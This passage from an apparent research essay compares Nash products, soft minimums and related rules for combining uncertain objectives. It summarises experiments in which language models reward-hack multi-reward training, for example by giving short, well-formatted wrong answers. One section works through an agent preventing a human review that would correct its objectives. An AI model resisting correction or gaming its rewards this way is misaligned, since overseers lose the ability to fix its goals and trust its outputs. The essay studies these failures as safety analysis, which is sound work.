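Under the soft minimum of expected gains, the agent is much less likely to build the machine. With β = 0.1, the probability is about 1 in 5,200, and otherwise the agent spends everything on welfare. Expected welfare is 99.98 and expected footage is 192. This is slightly better for both candidates than 98.6 and 145, because a tiny chance of building the machine gives up less expected welfare than ordinary filming does for the same expected footage.

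Lotteries also require a stricter cap. With a cap of 10,000 points, a lottery between the machine and full spending on welfare can give expected gains of 50 and about 5,050, which still beats the even split. A cap below 9,900 points, which is what 99 units of ordinary filming produce, removes this advantage. The cap must also apply to each outcome rather than to the average. If the designers cap the expected footage gain at 10,000, the agent builds the machine with a probability of 1%, just enough to reach the cap.

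### What the soft minimum's score guarantees

The soft minimum never exceeds the smallest gain, and the right candidate's gain can't be below the smallest one. If the right candidate is on the list, its gain is therefore at least the score:

g_right ≥ S.

A plan that scores 98.5 thus delivers at least 98.5 points on the right objective, whichever it is. The designers can infer this bound from the score before the agent acts, and it holds for every plan, with or without convexity. They learn much less from a Nash product of 1,000,000, which could come from gains of 1,000 and 1,000 or of 1 and 1,000,000.

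If the designers put probabilities p_i inside the logarithm, the guarantee depends on the candidate. Each term p_i exp(−βg_i) is at most the whole sum, so (a derivation)

g_i ≥ S_p − (1/β) log(1/p_i),

where S_p is the score with probabilities. At β = 0.1, a candidate with a probability of 1% can fall 46 points below the score. The version with 1/n is the special case where all the probabilities are equal.

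This guarantee is in points, so it means little if the units are wrong. When the designers counted footage in large points, the machine scored 1.00 and every candidate gained about 1 point or more, but welfare gained only 1 point out of a possible 100. In the original units, the guarantee is 98.5 points, which is excellent if welfare is the right candidate but less than 1% of what ordinary filming could deliver if footage is.

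The product's guarantee avoids this problem because it is a fraction of what each candidate could have had. But designers need to know M_i to interpret that fraction in practice, and for footage, M_i now comes from a machine that nobody intended.

### Duplicate candidates

An AI that generates its own candidates may list the same idea many times. If it lists nine copies of the footage objective and one welfare objective, the agent using the Nash product maximizes x · (100y)⁹ and spends 10 units on welfare instead of 50. Under the soft minimum with β = 0.1, welfare spending falls only from 98.6 units to 98.3. The copies multiply the weight of footage by nine, but a slightly higher footage gain offsets this because an objective's weight falls exponentially as its gain rises.

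The soft minimum's apparent advantage depends on the units. The table shows how many of the 100 units go to welfare in the original example, without the machine. All the figures are derivations.

| Copies of footage | Nash product | Soft minimum, 100 footage points per unit | Soft minimum, 1 point per unit | Soft minimum, 0.1 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 98.6 | 50 | 30.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 98.3 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
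| 99 | 1 | 98.1 | 27.0 | 0 |

Copies shift the required difference between the gains by log(number of copies)/β. For nine copies the shift is 22 points, which is negligible when footage can gain 10,000 points but decisive when it can gain only 10. In the last column, 99 copies leave welfare with nothing, while the product still gives it its guaranteed hundredth.

Duplicates also make exploits easier under the product. With one copy of footage and no lotteries, the machine has to produce more than 250,000 points to be worth building. With nine copies, about 11,600 points are enough, because the footage gain is raised to the ninth power in the product (a derivation).

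Correcting the weights for copies is also risky, because two candidates might agree on every plan anyone has tried but disagree about the machine. Merging them would discard this important disagreement.

jimrandomh wanted designers to specify every value several times from different angles, so that no single bug could cause a catastrophe. Whether that works depends on how the errors in the different versions are distributed.

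### Heavy-tailed errors

Some errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The usual example is a power law, where the chance of exceeding t falls in proportion to t^(−a) for some positive a.

Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, models a score as the true value V plus an independent error X, and models hard optimization as choosing at random among the options whose score exceeds a high threshold. If X is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the tail of V is lighter by more than a linear factor, the chosen option's expected true value approaches the average over all options as the threshold rises. If instead the tail of X is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the chosen option's expected true value rises without limit.

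Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for language models trained on a learned reward. Developers usually add a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. The paper shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited reward with almost no divergence. For example, suppose the error follows a power law with a = 2, and a policy behaves like the original model except that, one time in a million, it deliberately picks an output that scores above 10¹². Its expected score rises by about a million, while the KL divergence is at most 0.00006 (a derivation).

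The logarithm of the Nash product is the sum of the logarithms of the gains. If a gain exceeds t with probability t^(−a), its logarithm exceeds s with probability e^(−as), which is an exponential tail. The theorem about heavy tails requires a heavier tail than this, and the theorem about light tails requires a lighter one, so neither applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this intermediate case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their model, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential and independent of the goal. Selecting for a higher score raises the expected goal until it reaches a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. The plateau is higher when the error's rate λ is larger, because a larger λ means smaller errors. Their formula gives a plateau of 0.58 for λ = 1 and 0.90 for λ = 10.

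The same thing happens to welfare under a product. Suppose that an agent picks from a large collection of plans, that welfare gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that footage gains independently follow a power law starting at 1 point. The results of hard selection are as follows (derivations):

- With the plain sum, the expected welfare of the chosen plan returns to 50, the average over all plans. Thomas's conditions hold here, because footage is heavy-tailed and welfare has an upper limit.
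- With the product, the expected welfare reaches a plateau at 100(a + 1)/(a + 2), which is 67 for a = 1 and 75 for a = 2.
- With the soft minimum, the expected welfare approaches 100, since a score above t requires a welfare gain above t.

So far the product does better than the sum but can't benefit from further optimization. These results assume independence, which the machine violates because the plan with a million points of footage leaves almost no resources for welfare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls independence a really strong assumption. More ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. Treating optimization as random selection above a threshold is another strong assumption, since training has many biases.

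Without independence, the plateau can disappear. Suppose half the plans have a welfare gain of 80 and footage gains that follow a power law with a = 2, while the other half have a welfare gain of 10 and a = 1. Plans with low welfare are then more likely to have enormous footage gains. At a product above 64,000, about 99% of the surviving plans have the low welfare gain (a derivation). The soft minimum excludes these plans once the threshold passes 10. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the error is most heavy-tailed where the goal is worst. The expected goal then falls without limit as selection gets stricter, although the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal.

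The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters. If we take the logarithm within each outcome before averaging, the one-in-a-million jackpot above 10¹² adds only about 0.00003 to the average logarithm. But Nash's rule multiplies expected gains, so it averages first and the jackpot counts in full. Taking logarithms first would reduce the influence of heavy tails, but it can reject plans that are better for every candidate.

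Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, which is relevant to how much this matters for current systems.

### Independent measures and shared errors

Heavy tails are less of a problem when the candidates are separate measures of the same thing. Suppose two measures each equal the true value multiplied by an independent error factor, and that each factor exceeds t with probability 1/t. The chance of overrating a plan more than a thousandfold depends on how the designers combine the measures (derivations):

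| Combination | Chance of overrating a plan more than 1,000 times |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Geometric mean | about 1 in 67,000 |
| Minimum | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With two measures, one huge error is enough to raise the arithmetic mean, but raising the minimum takes two at once. For the geometric mean to exceed a thousand, the two errors have to multiply to more than a million. If the errors of n measures each follow a power law with exponent a, their minimum follows one with exponent na. So does their geometric mean, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the arithmetic mean keeps the exponent a. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise expect averages to be as heavy-tailed as the worst of the measures.

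Averaging any fixed number of independent evaluations with power-law errors makes extreme errors rarer but doesn't change the tail exponent, so sufficiently hard optimization still finds them. A commenter on Thomas's post cited the central limit theorem to suggest that averaging enough evaluations would smooth out the heavy tails, but the theorem describes the middle of the distribution rather than its tails.

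If each measure is V plus an error X_i, the soft minimum of the measures is exactly V plus the soft minimum of the errors. If the n errors are independent and have power-law tails with exponent a, their soft minimum has a power-law tail with exponent na, so it is still subexponential. If V is also normally distributed and independent of the errors, Thomas's theorem applies (a derivation), so the soft minimum delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

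The commenter required evaluations that are actually independent, and thought this would be very hard to achieve. Asking many people to rate something separately is not enough, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the happy-humans story, the candidates all come from the same videos and model of the world, so there is even less reason to expect their errors to be independent.

Neither the soft minimum nor the geometric mean removes an error that all candidates share. If a plan adds the same error to every gain, the soft minimum rises by the full error, and if it multiplies every gain by the same factor, the geometric mean is multiplied by that factor too. Adding more candidates doesn't help if they all use the same faulty instrument.

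Suppose the agent recognizes happiness by looking for smiles, both when it estimates welfare and when it counts footage. A plan that fills the world with smiling dolls then appears to produce gains of, say, 1,000 in welfare and 1,000,000 in footage, although nobody is happier. Capping the gains at 100 and 10,000, the most an honest plan can achieve on each, doesn't stop this plan, because the dolls reach both caps at once. They score a product of 1,000,000 and a soft minimum of 100, both higher than any honest plan can score (a derivation). Caps work against an exploit that inflates one candidate's gain while reducing another's, but they only limit the size of the error when an exploit inflates every candidate's gain.

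### Variables missing from every candidate

Designers may also care about something that no candidate includes. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about this case. The theorem assumes that a state of the world has several features, each with a minimum value, and that raising any feature takes resources. It also assumes that the proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those. Maximizing the proxy then lowers every other feature to its minimum. If one of them were higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy depends on.

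The theorem places few requirements on a proxy's formula. The soft minimum is continuous and increases with every gain, and the product does too when all the gains are positive. So if the candidates themselves fit the model, both rules count as proxies under the theorem, and they neglect a missing feature as completely as a single objective would (a derivation).

Suppose people value their privacy, but neither welfare nor footage measures it, and the agent can free another 30 units of resources by removing every existing privacy protection. The agent removes the protections under both rules, but divides the resulting 130 units differently. Under the product, it puts 65 units into each candidate. Under the soft minimum with β = 0.1, it puts 128.3 units into welfare (a derivation).

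Neth points out that the theorem alone does not show the result is worse than the starting point. In one of the paper's examples, the true utility is happiness plus beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and a constraint limits how high they can go. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimization ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is worse for someone who started with 3 of each, but slightly better for someone who started with 2 of each. How much damage the agent can do depends on how low the missing feature can go.

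A commenter on Thomas's post also objected that every improvement in the 2020 model requires giving something up. The model therefore leaves out improvements that require no sacrifice, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor, and agreements that benefit both sides. The theorem is convincing for an agent that has already found all of these, but a weak optimizer may improve the missing features by accident while it is still finding them.

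The obvious remedy is to add a candidate that includes the missing feature, privacy. With lotteries allowed, maximizing the product would then guarantee privacy a share of its maximum gain, but the shares guaranteed to welfare and footage would each fall from a half to a third.

The same commenter found a different result in the 2020 paper more interesting. If the designers can optimize gradually and keep changing which features the AI pursues, the outcome is reasonably good even though no single proxy is complete. This requires an AI that lets them change its objectives.

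### Protecting a mistaken candidate from correction

The essay *Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI* proposes an agent that maximizes the smallest expected utility over a set of utility functions. Each function assigns 0 to the status quo, meaning what would happen if the agent shut down immediately. The agent therefore acts only if doing so doesn't lower expected utility below 0 under any of the functions.

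A commenter raised a problem with this. Suppose one of the functions is a mistake, and the agent predicts that people will notice and build a new AI without that function. The agent then has an incentive to stop them from building the new AI, or to change the new AI to include the mistaken function.

The running example, without the machine, shows how this can happen under the product. The agent has its usual 100 units this year. Next year, people will review its objectives, conclude that footage was a mistake, and build a new AI that spends 300 units on welfare alone. The agent can spend 5 units to prevent the review and keep control of next year's resources. In the baseline, nobody spends anything in either year.

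If the agent permits the review, its best plan is to spend all of this year's units on footage, which gives total gains of 300 and 10,000 and a product of 3,000,000. If it prevents the review, it has 395 units in total and splits them evenly, which gives gains of 197.5 and 19,750 and a product of about 3,900,000. So the agent prevents the review, and welfare loses at least a third of what it would have had. Even with a smaller budget next year, when prevention is not worthwhile, the agent spends this year's units on footage to make up for the coming correction (derivations).

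With the soft minimum and β = 0.1, the agent permits the review. It can make enough footage this year to keep the footage candidate level with welfare, and the new AI then adds 300 points of welfare. But if footage yields 1 point per unit, that candidate can't gain more than 100 points before the review. The agent then prevents the review, because that raises the score from 100 to 190.6 (derivations).

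The reply in the exchange was that the status quo already includes people designing a later AI. Moving the baseline there removes the incentive in this example. If the agent shuts down, welfare gains 300 from the new AI, so a plan that leaves welfare with 197.5 now counts as a loss of 102.5, and the product rules it out. To stop the review without harming welfare, the agent would have to spend 300 units on welfare, which would leave it 95 units instead of 100, so it does better to permit the review (a derivation).

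The reply included an exception for a later AI whose utility function is not in the agent's set. Suppose the review concludes that both candidates were wrong, and the new AI will spend the 300 units on privacy. Neither candidate loses anything if the agent prevents this, and both can gain from the extra resources, so the agent prevents the review under either rule (a derivation). The protection therefore fails when the list is missing the right objective, which is when people most need to be able to correct it. The baseline is also hard to calculate because, as the essay notes, the agent has to predict things like how likely people are to build a friendly AI without its help.

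The commenter also worried that a function scoring far below the others would take up all the agent's attention. Assigning 0 to the status quo mostly prevents this, but a function much harder to raise would still absorb most of the resources. One participant in the exchange wondered whether a soft minimum might help. In the running example, it would help only if the units were already sensible, since a sharp soft minimum also favours whichever candidate gains points slowly.

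A more promising idea in the essay is to evaluate each function in the world where that function is right. In its example, an agent chooses among three outcomes. The first scores 5 on one function and 0 on the other, the second scores the reverse, and the third scores 3 on both. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that identifies the right function 75% of the time. If the agent follows the signal, each function's expected value in the world where it is right is 3.75, compared with 3 for the compromise. The product and the soft minimum are also higher when the agent follows the signal (a derivation).

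A review can serve as such a signal. Suppose next year's review gives all 300 units to whichever objective it picks, and it picks the right one 75% of the time. If the agent permits the review and splits this year's budget evenly, the expected score is 275 points if welfare is the right objective and 27,500 if footage is. Preventing the review would yield only 197.5 and 19,750, so an agent that maximizes the product permits it. With β = 0.1 and the original units, an agent that maximizes the soft minimum would still prevent the review unless the review was right about 97% of the time. A few units of filming are enough for the footage candidate, so this agent can keep nearly everything for welfare and has little reason to risk a wrong verdict (derivations).

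This kind of learning conflicts with another part of the proposal. The designers have to give the agent everything they already know to be confident that it won't make things worse by their standards. But if that information already accounts for whatever later observations could reveal about the right objective, the agent can't learn anything more from a review. The essay offers no clear way to resolve this conflict without weakening the safety guarantee.

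## What experiments on combined rewards have found

Developers often train language models on several combined rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Because training strongly optimizes the combined score, it tests whether a product or a minimum still produces good responses when one reward is easy to exploit. The experimenters know which reward matters most, unlike the designers in the happy-humans story, so they can measure the harm from exploiting the other.

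### When one reward is easier to earn

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a small model with a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for something like brevity. Each reward is 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions:

- the null action earns nothing;
- the easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary reward as well with probability η;
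- the hard action earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the responses with positive results more likely.

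The theorem covers every rule f that treats the two rewards alike, never falls when a reward rises, and scores one success above none. If η and ρ are both below 1 and each update equals its average value, training converges to the easy action from any starting policy. The easy action's advantage in expected score is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(one success) − f(no success)).

When a response doesn't earn both rewards, the easy action still earns one of them for certain, while the hard action sometimes earns neither.

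In a computed example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the policy starts with a 45% probability of choosing the hard action and a 5% probability of choosing the easy one. The true reward, which weights correctness nine times as heavily as the auxiliary reward, rises at first because the hard action becomes more likely relative to the null action. It then falls towards 0.19 as the easy action comes to dominate. Always choosing the hard action would have given a true reward of 0.83.

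The next table shows, by derivation, which rules from the earlier comparisons meet the theorem's conditions. The soft minimum is the 1/n version with β = 10.

| Rule, applied to each response | No success | One success | Both | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Soft minimum | 0 | 0.069 | 1 | yes |
| Sum of log(1 + g) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | yes |
| Minimum, product or geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

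The soft minimum gives very little credit for a single success, but the theorem requires only that the credit be positive. GRPO also magnifies small differences because it divides by the standard deviation. If no response in a group earns both rewards, a difference of 0.069 counts as much as a difference of 1. The shifted logarithm is no better, because its three levels are evenly spaced and GRPO treats it exactly like the sum.

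The minimum, the product and the geometric mean are the same rule when rewards are 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't apply to them, but they don't favour the hard action either. Each action scores 1 with probability η, so training favours whichever was more likely at the start. If η is zero, every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing (derivations).

All these rules combine the rewards within each response before averaging. Nash's rule instead averages the gains first and then multiplies them, so it falls outside the theorem for a different reason. In the computed example, with a baseline of zero, the product of expected rewards is largest when the policy takes the hard action 49% of the time and the easy action otherwise. The minimum of expected rewards is largest at 53%. The true reward is 0.51 or 0.53, well above 0.19 but far below 0.83 (derivations).

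### The minimum in training

Li and colleagues also trained real models, including two sizes of Qwen3, on mathematics problems. They gave one auxiliary reward to responses shorter than 200 tokens and another to any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. They compared several ways of combining the rewards, including the sum, the minimum, a sum of log-sigmoids (a function that levels off at high scores) and *trust-anchored gating*, a new rule that gives auxiliary credit only to correct responses. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts on about 1,500 held-out problems.

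| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Correctness only | 31.0 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Sum | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Minimum | 12.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 12.5 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Gating | 28.2 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 51.0 |

The product and the minimum coincide here, so it follows that the row for the minimum also tests the product within each response. The results are poor for both. With the brevity reward, the models learned to guess a bare answer in about nine tokens, and they were right about as often under the minimum as under the sum.

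Models trained on the minimum scored lower on it than the gated models did. The average minimum is the share of responses that are both correct and short. Training on the minimum brought this share to 12.5% for the smaller model and 20.5% for the larger, compared with 16.4% and 33.2% for the gated models. The minimum therefore did not fail simply because its best policy was bad. Under the minimum, a long correct solution earns as little as a wrong one, so the model has no reason to learn to solve a problem before it learns to be brief.

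With the negative-answer reward, the minimum rewards the model only on problems whose correct answer is negative. The smaller model learned from those few problems, and its accuracy stalled at 21.5%. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time, and its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

Two Llama models gave a similar result on a different set of problems. With the negative-answer reward, accuracy under the minimum was 6.7% for the 3B model and 12.1% for the 8B model, compared with about 77% after training on correctness alone. The minimum did better with the brevity reward, where both models kept accuracy between 55% and 62% by reasoning within the shorter limit.

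That last result is weak evidence for the minimum, because it comes from a single run and chance alone can apparently decide whether a run collapses. For 0/1 rewards, the log-sigmoid sum and the plain sum are equivalent under GRPO. Yet the 8B model trained on the plain sum also stayed between 55% and 62%, while the one trained on the log-sigmoid sum collapsed to between 26% and 29%.

The problem may also not appear in short experiments. Training a 30B model on the sum of correctness and negative answers matched correctness-only training for most of the run, but accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the correctness-only model.

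Gating works well here, but it does not hedge equally across the rewards, because the designer must choose which one to protect. Li and colleagues trained briefly on each reward alone and chose the one that changed the model's original behaviour least. This method selected correctness every time, although they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that the reward matches the true objective. If designers could reliably identify the right candidate this way, they would have much less need for a product or a soft minimum.

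### What a log-sigmoid does

The log-sigmoid sum comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). The sigmoid function turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Taking the logarithm gives

log σ(z) = −log(1 + exp(−z)) = −log(exp(−0) + exp(−z)).

The last expression is the soft minimum of 0 and z with β = 1. If we interpret σ(z) as the probability that a response is good enough in one respect, the sum of the log-sigmoids of several rewards is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good enough in every respect (a derivation).

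So the formula is both a Nash product of probabilities and a sum of soft minimums. However, each of these soft minimums compares one reward with zero, whereas the soft minimum over candidates compares the rewards with each other.

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is close to 1 for very low scores and close to 0 for very high ones. Unlike log g, log σ(z) stays finite at zero and for negative scores, and its slope never exceeds 1. It also smoothly caps how much a high score can add, so raising z from 4 to a million adds only 0.018 to the total.

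The machine that generates a million points of footage shows the benefit. Suppose the designers choose the even split as their reference and measure welfare in steps of 10 points and footage in steps of 1,000:

z_1 = (g_1 − 50)/10, z_2 = (g_2 − 5,000)/1,000.

The even split scores 2 log σ(0), or −1.39. The machine gains almost 0.69 on footage but loses much more on welfare, so it scores −4.91 and the agent doesn't build it. But if the designers measure welfare in steps of 100 points, the machine scores −0.97 and the agent builds it (derivations). The cap limits what an exploit can gain, but how much the agent will sacrifice for that gain depends on the step the designers choose.

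The training runs on Qwen and Llama could not test this protection because their rewards were always 0 or 1, which left no extreme scores to cap. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, each success adds exactly 2 points to the log-sigmoid sum, so the sum is linear in the number of successes. Their result shows that a log-sigmoid doesn't prevent an easy reward from replacing a hard one, but it doesn't show whether a log-sigmoid helps when one reward can become very large.

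### A function that treats losses differently

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested a function that is logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses. A simple version is

f(g) = log(1 + g) for g ≥ 0, and f(g) = 1 − exp(−g) for g < 0.

The agent sums f(g_i) over the candidates. At g = 0, both pieces of f have value 0, slope 1 and second derivative −1, so they join smoothly. Above the baseline, the rule is a Nash product with a shift of 1. Below it, the rule ranks losses in the same order as a soft minimum with β = 1 (derivations).

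This solves the product's problem with negative gains without giving every candidate an absolute veto. A loss of 1 point lowers the combined reward by 1.72, which another candidate can offset by gaining about 4.6 points from its baseline. A loss of 3 points lowers it by 19.1, which is close to a veto because offsetting it takes a gain of about 190 million points (derivations).

The protection works only if the exploit causes a loss relative to the baseline. In the running example, the machine leaves welfare 1 point above the baseline, so the exponential penalty does not apply. The machine scores 14.5 and the even split 12.4, so without lotteries the agent builds the machine. If the designers move the baseline to the even split, the machine lowers welfare by 49 points and the exponential penalty easily rules it out (derivations).

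Units matter too. If the designers make each welfare point a hundred times larger, the same fall of 49 points becomes a fall of 0.49 and lowers the split function's value by only 0.63. The machine's footage gain raises that value by 13.8, so the agent builds the machine even with the new baseline (this result is derived, not experimental). An experiment with one baseline and one set of units therefore can't establish that a split function is safe in general.

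### Weights that respond to neglected rewards

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights during training, which can imitate a product or a soft minimum of average rewards. Let μ_i be the current average of reward i, measured from the baseline. Training can weight each reward by the chosen rule's partial derivative with respect to μ_i, and update the weights as the averages change (a derivation). The rule then combines averages, as Nash's does, so a long correct response still earns credit for being correct.

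*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of this general type. Its mathematics experiment gave separate rewards for accuracy, using the required format and staying within a length limit. With equal fixed weights on these rewards, the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

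Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), sets each reward's weight by multiplying three signals, which measure how far the reward lags behind the average, how much it varies, and whether it has stopped improving. They call this a "soft conjunction", but it applies to the signals. The training reward is still a weighted sum, so the experiment does not test a product or soft minimum of the rewards themselves.

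The signal for lagging rewards does resemble one. For a constant k and an average μ̄ over all the rewards, it is

log(1 + exp(k(μ̄ − μ_i))) = −log σ(k(μ_i − μ̄)).

Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 while format and length both average 0.95. With k = 5, the default in the mathematics experiment, this signal is 13 times as large for accuracy as for either of the others. The marginal weight on accuracy would be 9.5 times as large as on either of the others under the Nash product, and 70 times as large under a soft minimum with β = 5 (derivations).

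The comparison methods were equal weights and two versions of DRBO, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2025). DRBO-inverse raises the weight of low-scoring rewards, and DRBO-delta raises the weight of rewards that are improving quickly. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, on scales from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the product and the soft minimum with β = 0.1, both computed from these averages (derivations).

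| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Product (thousands) | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 81 | 24.7 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 334 | 37.5 |
| DRBO-inverse | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 409 | 43.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 467 | 50.9 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 296 | 54.8 |

AMRP was the only method that improved accuracy over the untrained model. The soft minimum ranks it highest, as designers who care mainly about accuracy would. The product ranks it below every other trained model, because the other models' large proportional gains in format and length outweigh their lost accuracy.

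The product's ranking changes completely if the designers use the untrained model as the baseline instead of zero. Equal weights and both versions of DRBO score below the untrained model on accuracy, so the product excludes them and AMRP wins. Here, the choice of baseline protects accuracy more than multiplying does.

DRBO-inverse is the closest of these methods to a minimum, but training with it still lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with the untrained model. Giving more weight to the lowest reward was therefore not enough to preserve accuracy. DRBO-inverse worked better in a task that required answers with citations, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.1 for correctness, compared with 37.4 for equal weights and 65.7 for AMRP.

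The optimizer also has a large effect on accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GRPO with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, accuracy with equal weights rose from 37.5 to 54.3. AMRP reached 57.8, only 3.5 points higher. Comparing aggregation rules under a single algorithm can therefore greatly overstate the importance of the rule.

The main tables report single runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Adding the three signals instead of multiplying them gave an accuracy of 57.6, about 3 points lower. But changing the method's other settings gave accuracies between 54.5 and 60.7, so this difference only slightly supports multiplication. In a further experiment on open-ended questions, the same reward model scored the responses during training and evaluation, so higher scores there don't show that AMRP resists errors in the reward model.

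### Several judges of the same response

A developer may also have several reward models that are all meant to measure the same quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the worst case (the hard minimum) and an uncertainty-weighted score.

The uncertainty-weighted score is close to a soft minimum if the penalty for uncertainty is proportional to the variance of the scores. For small β, the 1/n version of the soft minimum is approximately (a derivation)

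S′ ≈ mean − (β/2) · variance.

With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 0.1, both sides are about 1.967. The approximation fails when the scores are far apart. Once one judge's score is more than 1/β above the mean, raising it further lowers the total under a variance penalty (also a derivation). With log-sum-exp, raising a score never lowers the total. A test of a variance penalty is therefore informative about a soft minimum only while the judges roughly agree.

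A later study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found limits to such ensembles. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), the study found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before developers train them as reward models. Even then, all the members sometimes make the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab measure how much independence an ensemble really has. If J judges have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean is as large as that of

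J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. With equal variances, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 (a derivation). A minimum makes extreme overestimates much rarer when errors are independent, and these judges were far from independent.

They also compared the minimum with the mean and four other rules, including an uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on the covariance of the judges' errors. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked the answer it scored highest. They used some of the problems to fit the rules and kept 120 for the final test, where an exact check determined which answers were right.

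With five judges and all 32 answers, no rule was detectably better or worse than the mean at picking correct answers. The largest difference was 0.025, or three problems out of 120. Using five judges instead of one helped more than the choice of rule, raising the share of correct choices by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). The rules differed in how much they overstated the quality of the answer they picked. The minimum overstated it more than the mean did, and only the covariance weighting matched the mean.

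This is weak evidence against the minimum. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, and on 59% of problems it produced no correct answer, so no rule could have picked one. Picking the best of 32 answers also optimizes much less strongly than hundreds of training steps, which can teach a model to produce answers it would almost never have written before.

### The missing direct comparison

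None of the three 2026 studies directly compares the Nash product with log-sum-exp under equal optimization pressure and with a known true objective. Li and colleagues used a known objective and equal training budgets, but did not test log-sum-exp over the rewards, and with their 0/1 rewards the product equals the minimum. Yuan and colleagues tested neither formula.

Afrin and Shihab's design comes closest to a fair comparison, because every rule chose from the same answers and an exact check determined the result. Researchers could add the product and the soft minimum by rescoring those answers. They would have to choose the product's baseline and the soft minimum's sharpness before seeing the test results.

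The test would also need to be larger. For some of the rules, the estimated difference from the mean was 0.008, equivalent to one test problem, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.042. Distinguishing a difference of that size from zero would require about 14 times as many test problems, or roughly 1,600 (a derivation). Even a clear result would not show how the two formulas behave when the candidate objectives reward different things, because all five judges score the same quality.
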